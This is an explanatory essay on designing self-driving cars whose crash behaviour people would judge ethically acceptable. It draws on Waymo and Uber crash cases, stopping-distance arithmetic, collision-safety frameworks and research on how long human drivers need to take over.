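# Designing self-driving cars whose failures people would judge ethically acceptable

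## What it means for a vehicle to fail acceptably

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system made up of hardware and software does the driving instead of a human. Such cars can crash less often than human drivers. In *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, ConsumerAffairs reported on four US cities where Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs cars without drivers. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. Some crashes still happen, and in some of those the system cannot prevent contact in the last second or two. It must still steer and brake, following priorities that engineers set long before. Designing for acceptable failure means choosing those priorities so that people who examine the crash afterwards would accept what the car did.

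A crash in Santa Monica, California, illustrates how much time a car may have to react. On 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school, and a Waymo robotaxi struck her. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, recorded that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that Waymo reported minor injuries. The car had no safety operator inside, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

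Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for hard braking on dry asphalt. In that time the controller, which chooses the path and turns it into steering, braking and acceleration, had to determine how hard to brake and whether to stay in the lane. Waymo's account mentions only braking, but holding the wheel straight is also a choice, and it could be the wrong one on another street.

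### From sensor to brake

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Perception software combines their signals, identifies objects and tracks them from moment to moment. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software compares the paths open to the car, given its speed, the movements of the objects around it and the grip of the road, and selects one. Control software turns that path into commands. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* explains that braking commands go to an electronic brake system, and that anti-lock and stability functions keep the car from skidding.

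Each stage works on estimates. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers describes perception as a probability distribution over possible worlds. A shape at the edge of a parked SUV might be 70% likely to be a child and 30% likely to be a bag in the wind, and the planner has to pick one path that is tolerable in both worlds. Errors also pass from one stage to the next, so if perception misses a pedestrian entirely, even a well-designed planner won't protect that person.

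Whether a human can step in depends on the level of automation. SAE International's standard J3016 defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and *Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) describes the 2016 edition. Up to Level 2, the human watches the road and the system only assists. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, but a human must take over when it issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system can handle the driving even if nobody responds, but only within set operating conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. A Level 5 system is not limited to such conditions.

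Crash behaviour matters most at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 designer can plan for the human to take over in a bad situation, but that does not work when only 0.7 seconds remain. In an early paper on the ethics of automated crashes, Goodall (2014) concluded that if the human cannot take control in time, a computer is responsible for what the car does before impact. At Level 4, where Waymo's robotaxis operate, the designer has no human driver to count on.

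### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a broken component, such as a leaking brake line, a computer that restarts or a lidar that stops working. The usual remedy is duplication. According to BGR, Waymo's cars have redundant computing and braking, and those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have an independent emergency brake. But the reaction to a fault can also cause harm. Some of the injuries to test drivers that BGR describes came from abrupt stops, including "nogo" events, in which an internal problem shuts down the autonomous systems completely. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026), one Zoox employee said that such shutdowns cause very hard braking even at high speed.

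In a failure of perception or prediction, every part works but the car misjudges what is around it or what will happen next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, recalls in the 2021 roundtable that his team tested a commonly used vision system and found it weak at detecting people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. With a little visual noise added, it missed them through long stretches of video in which any human viewer could see them. SlashGear reported that Zoox recalled all its vehicles in July 2026 after one had trouble with heavy smoke at a fire scene. Cars also sometimes brake hard for debris that does not exist.

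A second set of brakes does not help when a car fails to recognize a person. These recognition errors raise an ethical problem even before any crash, because they affect some people more than others. Koopman points out that a learned system only determines whether an object is statistically similar to the people in its training data. Wheelchair users seldom appear in randomly sampled data, so the car is more likely to miss them.

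Some collisions happen even when everything works. Goodall expected them even with perfect sensors, components and algorithms. In September 2026, a car drove into the back of a Waymo car stopped at a red light in Atlanta, according to the company's crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026). Two months earlier, on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, a car struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit an oncoming Waymo robotaxi (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, 2026). "Inevitable collision state" is the engineering term for a situation in which every remaining path ends in contact.

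Crashes of this sort may be common. The Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far that year, and the Waymo was stationary in 82 of them. Being stationary is only a hint about fault, since a car can also stop in a bad place.

The Santa Monica collision fits more than one category. Everything worked from the moment the child appeared, but the car may have failed ten seconds earlier to predict that a child might appear, given the school, the drop-off hour and the row of double-parked cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is still examining how automated systems anticipate sudden pedestrian movements in school zones, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026). Kuipers would focus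 on the earlier moment. He argues that driving skill lies in recognising the "upstream decision points" at which a driver can still avoid the dilemma, and every learner knows to slow down on a narrow street where something might appear.

### Graceful degradation, and what "ethically" adds

Engineers have long wanted machines to lose abilities in steps instead of all at once, which they call graceful degradation. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) makes the idea precise with two quantities: whether a function still operates (*o* = 1 if it does) and how well it performs (*p*). A fail-operational system keeps both at their normal values after a fault. In a fail-degraded system, *o* is still 1 but *p* is below normal, as when one of several overlapping sensors fails and the car detects less. A fail-safe system abandons the trip and brings the vehicle to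 a safe state, using either the normal driving software or a separate "safe halt" function.

What a car must still be able to do after a fault depends on the fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) separates faults after which the car should keep driving in a reduced way from those after which it only needs to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. A remote human operator can also be part of the response. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues tested delivery vehicles with an onboard monitor that passes control to such an operator when needed.

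None of this settles who bears the loss. Suppose a fault halves a car's braking power at 30 mph. At the deceleration used above, its braking distance grows from about 13 metres to 26. If the car continues at 30 mph, the passengers arrive on time, but every pedestrian ahead of them bears the added risk. Because braking distance rises with the square of speed, the car would have to slow to about 21 mph to bring the distance back to 13 metres. Both responses count as degraded operation in the engineering sense, and preferring the slower one because only it leaves the pedestrians no worse off is an ethical judgement.

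A failure is ethically graceful when people would accept, on examination, the choices left to the vehicle. In *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), the Future of Life Institute expected that working out rules for a self-driving car's decisions in critical situations would need both ethicists and computer scientists. It also said designers should use a faster approximation when a computer cannot evaluate an ethical standard quickly enough to guide its behaviour. If a car has only 0.7 seconds to respond, its designers have to do much of the moral reasoning in advance.

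### Three meanings of "acceptable"

People use the word in at least three ways, and arguments about self-driving cars often slide from one to another.

Failing acceptably can mean failing in ways that people say they accept. Researchers can measure this with surveys. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online poll by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which millions of people chose whom a car should hit. William Widen, the lawyer in the 2021 roundtable, objects that a poll cannot determine ethical principles. He is right that popularity does not make a rule just, but designers still need the information from surveys because a car that behaves in ways most people find repugnant will not stay on the road for long.

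Failing acceptably can also mean having met the requirements of the law and reasonable care. A driver owes a duty of care to anyone whom careless driving could hurt, and a regulator or court can ask whether an automated system met a comparable standard. Meeting technical standards is only part of this. Borenstein and colleagues give the example of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car that met the rear-end collision standards of its day despite its dangerously placed fuel tank.

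"Acceptable" can also mean justifiable by moral argument. In this sense, a design is acceptable if the reasons for it are sound, regardless of public opinion or the law. Borenstein and colleagues apply to self-driving cars the principle that designers are morally responsible for the foreseeable effects of what they build, though they acknowledge that how much a designer can foresee is disputed.

After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo defended its robotaxi by comparing it with a human driver. Waymo's own model estimated that a human in the same situation would have made impact at 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for the robotaxi, The Washington Times reported. Many people would probably find that persuasive and call the result acceptable.

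The car may also have broken the law. Santa Monica Next gave the school-zone limit as 15 mph and judged that the car was likely exceeding it. If that limit applied at the time, driving at 17 mph was unlawful even if a human driver would have done worse. NHTSA has opened a preliminary evaluation of the car's conduct, as KFI AM 640 reported in *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026).

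The 2 mph difference matters because braking distance depends on the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping completely from 15 mph takes 15², or 225. A car at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same spot would have stopped with about a tenth of the distance to spare. This is a rough estimate that ignores the child's own movement, and the margin disappears if the true speed was 16 mph instead of "about 17".

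A car's speed can be legal but still ethically unacceptable. A designer can foresee that children run out from between cars outside a school, and slowing down delays the passenger by a few seconds. By that reasoning, even 15 mph may have been too fast. But if robotaxis crawled past every parked car, passengers would go back to human drivers, who crash more.

Consequentialists and deontologists disagree about how to weigh harms in a crash. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results, so the designer should have the car choose the path with the least expected harm, whoever suffers it. Deontologists hold that some acts are obligatory or forbidden whatever their results, because people have rights and duties toward one another. They might forbid a car to swerve into a bystander on the pavement, even if swerving would spare two people in the road.

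Nyholm (2018) surveys the debate over crash ethics, covering consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and contractualism. The first two have the most direct counterparts in software, because a designer can program the controller to minimise expected harm and can write prohibitions as constraints on the car's path.

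## Why some crashes cannot be avoided

A rule against hitting pedestrians helps only while the car has at least one path that avoids them. When every path leads to a collision, the car is in an inevitable collision state. The roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced this concept in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), and their definition accounts for how both the machine and nearby obstacles can move. A state includes speed and heading as well as position, so a collision that is avoidable at 20 km/h can be unavoidable from the same spot at 60 km/h.

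*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on motion planning, describes a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall only 2 metres away. Its momentum will carry it into the wall whatever the controller does. The region includes every state from which a collision is inevitable. At low speeds, it is almost the same as the set of states in which the vehicle is already touching an obstacle, but it grows quickly as speed rises. If the wall is too wide to steer around and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the region extends half a metre from the wall at 10 km/h and 48 metres at 100 km/h.

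Investigators can work out afterwards when a car entered such a state. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes a method that uses the recorded paths of the other vehicles to search for any path that would have let the car escape. The search allows only manoeuvres inside the friction circle, the limit that tyre grip places on braking, accelerating and turning combined. With 8 m/s² of grip, for example, a car that swerves at 4.8 m/s² can brake at only 6.4 m/s². If the search finds no escape from some moment onward, the collision was unavoidable from then on. The method assumes that the other drivers would not have reacted to the car within the short period it examines. It also needs a recording of what everyone did next, which no controller has on the road.

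### Perfect sensors and unpredictable people

Better sensors would not prevent every crash. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) imagines a car that has complete information about its surroundings and reacts almost instantly. It is waiting at a red light with other vehicles queued on every side when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car has no room to escape, so at best it can make the impact less severe.

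In a companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall adds that a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a loaded tractor-trailer needs about eight. To be truly safe, a car would have to correctly predict the movements of everyone nearby for that long. Some drivers approach a stopped queue at speed and move into a turning lane at the last moment. Until they do, their movement looks the same as the start of a rear-end crash. A car that took evasive action every time would itself be dangerous. Removing human drivers would not remove the problem, because cars also collide with animals, pedestrians and cyclists. Goodall counts 256,000 US crashes with wildlife in 2000, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists.

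Roboticists have found the same trade-off in much smaller machines. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tested model racing cars with a backup safety controller. Looking further ahead could reduce the chance of a collision, but it also made the backup controller intervene far more often. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that a robot that strictly avoids inevitable collision states in a crowd has to stop and wait too often to be useful. Their alternative estimates the probability of a collision from each state and lets the robot proceed if that probability is low enough. Somebody has to decide what counts as low enough, and the people in the crowd bear part of the risk.

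A crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026 closely resembled Goodall's example. A driverless Waymo was waiting at a red light in the right-hand of two left-turn lanes. An SUV approached from behind at high speed, crossed two lanes to the left into the Waymo's lane, and then veered right. Its front left side hit the Waymo's rear right side, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. This is Waymo's own account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). Waymo filed it under the order described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and such a report does not establish fault.

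Waymo's account mentions no queue around the car, so it may have had room to move, but it probably didn't have time. The filing gives no speed for the SUV, but at 100 km/h it would have covered the last 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. A car pulling away at 3 m/s² moves about 5 metres in that time, and here that would have taken it into a junction against a red light. Because the SUV veered right at the end, moving right could also have put the Waymo directly in its path. In Phoenix, a speeding SUV crossed a junction and hit two Waymos that were waiting at the lights, injuring a passenger in one of them. Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư*, which relays US news coverage, reports that Waymo put the SUV's speed at more than 128 km/h on a road with a 56 km/h limit.

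Goodall argues that crashes like these still raise an ethical question for the designer, even though somebody else caused them. A vehicle can behave badly without being legally liable, and he thinks it should try to protect everyone, including the people at fault. In Scottsdale, the person seriously injured was the driver who hit the Waymo.

### Speed and spacing

When the car itself is moving, its designers have much more influence over whether it ever reaches an inevitable collision state. The distance it needs to stop is

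*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the car brakes at 8 m/s². The car has 10 − *vt* metres left once braking starts, so if it cannot stop, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*a*(10 − *vt*)).

| Speed when the pedestrian appears | Distance needed to stop | Result at 10 metres |
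|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.0 m | stops 4 m short |
| 40 km/h | 9.9 m | stops just short |
| 45 km/h | 12.3 m | hits at 22 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 14.8 m | hits at 32 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 20.7 m | hits at 47 km/h |

The jump between 40 and 45 km/h is so large because braking reduces *v*², the square of the car's speed, by the same amount in every metre. Speed therefore falls slowly at first and steeply at the end, so a car without enough room to stop misses the metres in which it would have slowed most.

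Swerving does not reliably prevent the crash at 50 km/h. Without braking, the car reaches the pedestrian 0.72 seconds after first sighting them, which leaves 0.52 seconds for steering. Even if the tyres instantly used all their grip to move the car sideways, it would shift by only about 1.1 metres. That might be enough to miss someone at the very edge of its path, but the car would hit someone in the middle at close to full speed.

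On a wet road with half the grip, even the car at 30 km/h would need 10.3 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 6 km/h. Designers who let the car keep the same speed in the rain accept that risk on the pedestrian's behalf.

Leaving a wider gap between the car and the parked vehicles it passes also gives it more time to brake. If the pedestrian walks out from behind a van at 1.5 metres per second, one more metre of clearance gives the car another 0.67 seconds. At 50 km/h, that lets it start braking 9 metres earlier, which is enough to stop before reaching the pedestrian instead of hitting them at 32 km/h. With a child running at twice the pedestrian's speed, the car would gain only half the extra time and would hit the child at about 6 km/h. But the extra metre also brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Goodall treats crossing the yellow line to give a cyclist more room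 as an ethical decision because it moves risk from one person to another.

These figures support Kuipers's point about upstream decisions. Whoever set the approach speed and side clearance made the most important choice, possibly months earlier, and may have had little legal guidance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that the Santa Monica collision happened 40 feet outside the 15 mph school zone, on a stretch with a 25 mph limit.

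### What a formal guarantee can promise

Nobody can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, so researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that can be met. One is passive motion safety, which means that if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens. Inria, the French research institute for computer science, describes a method called PassAvoid that provides this guarantee. At each time step, PassAvoid selects a command that keeps the robot in states from which it can still stop before contact.

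The promise holds only if the brakes deliver the expected deceleration, the sensors detect whatever is in range, and hidden objects approach the car no faster than an assumed maximum speed. With the figures used above and a view that ends 10 metres ahead, a car can pass at 40 km/h if nothing hidden moves towards it. If a hidden person could run towards it at 3 metres per second, the safe speed falls to about 31 km/h. The sensors' field of view therefore limits what the designer can promise, a relationship Fraichard set out to study in his work on levels of motion safety for self-driving cars.

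Strict passive safety is not practical on an ordinary two-lane road. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h would have to be about 42 metres apart for one to stop before the other reached it, but oncoming cars routinely pass within a metre or two. A car can drive there only by assuming that oncoming drivers will stay in their lane. Passive safety also does not prevent collisions after the car has stopped. The Waymo in Scottsdale met the standard because it had stopped before the collision, but a person still went to hospital.

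Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, makes assumptions about other drivers explicit. It sets formal distance rules meant to keep a car from causing a crash, and accepts that others may still crash into it. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*αρ*² + (*v* + *αρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

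or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *u* that of the car in front. The formula describes a bad case: the leading car brakes at its maximum, *B*, while the follower accelerates at *α* throughout its response time *ρ* and only then brakes, at a rate of at least *b*. Take both cars at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.2 seconds, *α* at 2 m/s², *b* at 6 and *B* at 8. The required gap is 7.8 metres.

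If the leading car hits a stationary truck, it stops almost instantly, much faster than any brakes allow, and the car behind would need a gap of nearly 20 metres to avoid hitting it. A designer could make the car always keep 20 metres, but other drivers would keep cutting into the gap. The values in the formula therefore depend on a judgement about which bad cases a careful driver has to prepare for. The framework has comparable rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where a pedestrian may be hidden, and each depends on similar limits on what other people will reasonably do. All of these rules rely on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly.

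### Templeton's objection

In the 2016 essay *Yikes*, the technologist Brad Templeton argues that a well-designed car will almost never face the crash dilemmas that ethicists discuss. Many of those dilemmas begin with failed brakes. Templeton says this will never happen to a robotic car, because it has two braking systems, tests them each time it slows down and goes in for repair at the first sign of trouble. It also has the locations of crosswalks, measures the road's grip and takes blind corners slowly. He expects any failure to be strange and unlikely to leave the car with a choice of whom to hit.

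Duplicated brakes make complete brake failure unlikely, though no machine is certain never to fail. They don't prevent crashes caused by the car's errors of perception or prediction, or by other drivers.

Slowing down in advance is the stronger part of the argument, and the table above supports it. It works best where the danger is predictable, as at a crosswalk or a blind corner. But people also step off the kerb in places where nothing marks the danger. To stop for someone who appears 3 metres ahead, the car in the example would have to travel below 20 km/h on every street where a person might step out. Slowing down also cannot protect the car from a driver coming up behind.

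Templeton focuses on cases in which a car must choose between victims. He guesses that such cases are hundreds of billions of miles apart, admits that he lacks data, and asks researchers to collect it. He then supposes that one such dilemma occurs for every 10,000 road deaths and that robotic cars would halve those deaths. Deploying the cars would then save 5,000 people for each dilemma, so postponing deployment to perfect the cars' choices would lead to far more deaths than better choices could prevent.

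Given those numbers, this argument against delay is hard to fault. But it doesn't address the more common case of one pedestrian, one car and too little road, where the controller has to divide the available grip between braking and steering, or settle how fast the car should have been going. In reply to a similar criticism, Goodall argues that ethical decisions arise wherever there is risk, and that real ones are harder than the philosophers' puzzles because the outcome of every option is uncertain.

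### Who hits whom

Crash reports from automated fleets show roughly how often the car had a decision to make. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes in which the system was engaged. Among 446 rear-end crashes, it was the vehicle in front in 97%. The most common crashes with the system engaged were rear-end collisions and sideswipes while the automated vehicle was stopped or slowing, followed by other drivers backing into it.

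Many of these crashes were minor. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The automated vehicle was stationary in 429 crashes (58%) and was the striking vehicle in 68 (9%). In the 159 crashes that were definitely or possibly serious enough to report, it was stationary in 38% and striking in 14%. The figures for all crashes therefore make the fleets look more passive than they are in the more serious ones.

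Automation has reduced the crashes a car can cause much more than those in which another driver hits it. Teoh and colleagues also compared driverless Waymos with human drivers on the same kinds of roads. Human drivers strike and are struck at the same rate, 0.43 times per million miles, because every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle in each role. The Waymos ran into the car ahead twice in about 50 million miles, a rate 91% lower. Other drivers ran into them 13 times, a rate 40% lower, though the sample is too small to rule out no difference. Waymo reports a similar pattern over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. By its figures, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

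Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that happened from August 2025 to March 2026 and involved an injury or a deployed airbag. In 48 of them, the Waymo was hit from behind, and in 24 of those it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The Waymos' own mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad place. In October 2025, one stopped in the right-hand lane of US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge because it was not cleared for freeway driving. Nothing touched the Waymo, but an SUV that tried to go around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

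Witnesses can also disagree about whether a stop was justified. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) describes a driver who pushed another car into the back of a Waymo. Both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while the company said the car was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver at the rear for following too closely. Westword also counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos, none considered the Waymo's fault. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind.

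Crashes in which a moving car injures a person outside it are much rarer. Waymo lists 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in its 271 million miles. In some of these the other person probably ran into the car, since Teoh and colleagues found that the automated vehicle struck the other person in only 3 of the 20 more serious crashes of this kind. That sample is very small, but if the same ratio held for Waymo's 24 crashes, its cars would have struck and injured someone about four times, or roughly once every 70 million miles. Understanding AI estimates that the fleet drove more than 100 million miles in seven months. At that pace, there would be two or three crashes a year in which the controller's choices in the last second determine how badly someone is hurt.

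## Why a human often cannot take over in time

The controller would not have to make these last-second choices if a human could make them instead. Level 3 cars rely on a human to take over, which works when the car can anticipate the problem, such as a motorway exit or roadworks marked on its map, but is much harder when a hazard appears suddenly.

### From the alert to the first touch

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet at 100 km/h when the car sounds an alert. The driver has to notice the sound, look up, and work out where the other vehicles are and what has gone wrong. They then have to decide whether to brake, steer or do both, put down the tablet, and get their hands and feet to the controls. Once they have braked or steered, they still have to steady the car. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres for every second this takes.

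Drivers sometimes take over before they have looked back at the road. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* describes a simulator experiment in which 18 to 26% of participants did this. For a moment, neither they nor the system was watching the road. An earlier message asking participants to monitor the road reduced the share to less than 2.6%, but a car can only send such a message if it detects some sign of trouble in advance.

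Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. The common thresholds for that input are turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). A driver who has just crossed one of these thresholds has hardly changed the car's path or speed.

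The broadest measurements of takeover time come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Differences between the tasks explain much of that range. Participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20.

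People take over faster when the situation is urgent, averaging 2.25 seconds in the most urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. People with time to spare use it, so some of the delay in calm conditions is a choice. Other delays are harder to overcome. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds, and having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few studies tested closed eyes.

Participants were also one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Takeover times in the experiments are therefore probably shorter than in ordinary driving, since people in a simulator soon learn to expect a request. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for months may respond to each request more like a participant facing their first.

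Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than these averages. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, so most people respond fairly quickly but some take far longer. A system designed around a takeover time of 2.72 seconds would not give those slower drivers enough time.

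Attentive drivers can take over faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported for four vehicle manufacturers. The people at the wheel were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

### Driving well again

Drivers need time to regain steady control after they take over. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) analysed two driving-simulator experiments set on a city road. Drivers needed 8 to 10 seconds after taking over before their speed and steering settled, and their heart rate and skin conductance took longer to do so.

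Other studies found slower recoveries. Gruden and colleagues describe three experiments in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in command, which took 11.5 to 28.7 seconds on average. In another study, about a quarter of drivers still spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane over five minutes after the takeover. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, cite 35 to 40 seconds for steady control of the car's sideways position. The numbers differ partly because the researchers measured different things, from smooth steering to the driver's own confidence, but all are several times longer than the average time to the first input.

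Recordings from real traffic also suggest that the danger continues after the human takes control. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 2,031 takeovers in which a Level 2 car, whose driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

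This does not prove that the system would have handled those moments better. Drivers often step in because a situation is already getting worse, and it may keep getting worse while they brake. Many of them were also well prepared, since in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system disengaged. A Level 3 driver who has been watching a film would be less prepared.

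### The time available

Highway engineers allow drivers far more time to react than a sudden hazard leaves them. Goodall notes that, at 100 km/h, US design guidance gives a driver 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive and react to an unusual situation. Liang and colleagues found similar recommendations, of 5 to 15 seconds, in studies of takeover requests. Experiments commonly used 7 seconds, but some researchers found that drivers still had a poor grasp of their surroundings after that time.

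Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation:

warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver needs to do something useful after the first input. In the studies compared, the recommended warnings allowed a takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus an average buffer of 6 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car would have to recognise the problem 240 metres ahead to give that much warning. A much longer warning is not necessarily safer, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the request to take over as a false alarm.

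UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, has a margin of about this size. When the system reaches a limit, it must issue a takeover request and keep driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to stop, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe fault, it may begin at once. But if a collision is imminent, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

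| Interval | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a sudden hazard | 1–2 s | 28–56 m |
| Average time to the driver's first input | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Warning often used in experiments | 7 s | 194 m |
| Time for speed and steering to settle after the first input, in a simulator | 8–10 s | 222–278 m |
| Minimum wait under Regulation 157 before an ordinary automatic stop | 10 s | 278 m |

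Most people can start driving within ten seconds, but they may need longer to drive well. An average driver who made the first input after 2.72 seconds and then needed 8 to 10 seconds to settle would take 11 to 13 seconds in all. These figures come from different experiments, so the total is only a rough guide.

Aircraft autopilots also hand control back to humans. In PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?*, the roboticist Aaron Steinfeld points out that a pilot generally has time to work out what is happening, whereas someone in a car may have a second or two to understand the situation and act. Pilots also receive extensive training and regular evaluation.

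Some takeover requests come even later. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations where they could not stay in their lanes. One car issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both intervals are shorter than the fastest mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection.

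In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which leaves hardly more time. A driver who matched the fastest mean, 0.69 seconds, would start to brake about 40 centimetres from the pedestrian and hit them at 49 km/h, whereas the controller would hit them at 32 km/h.

### The crash in Tempe

In the best-known crash of this kind, in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, at 10 pm (Narayanan, 2019, *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*). Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene, but the operator did not prevent the crash.

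The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

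The system detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back any braking for one second, a delay Uber had programmed because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took hold of the steering wheel just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

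The car had enough time to stop in the 5.6 seconds after detection. From 44 mph, it needed about 28 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, so braking that hard from 2 seconds before impact would have left more than 10 metres to spare. Even braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph.

If maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, Uber's software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, leaving any harder braking to the operator. In effect, the design relied on the operator to make an unavoidable crash less severe, although the operator was less able than the software to brake in time. The safety board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

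### Why watching is harder than driving

Discipline matters for an operator like Uber's, but the task of monitoring an automated car makes it hard to maintain. Banks and colleagues describe humans as notoriously poor at staying vigilant, and cite design researcher Donald Norman's argument that automation is most dangerous when it works consistently most of the time. As uneventful hours add up, the driver has more reason to trust the system and gets less practice at catching its mistakes.

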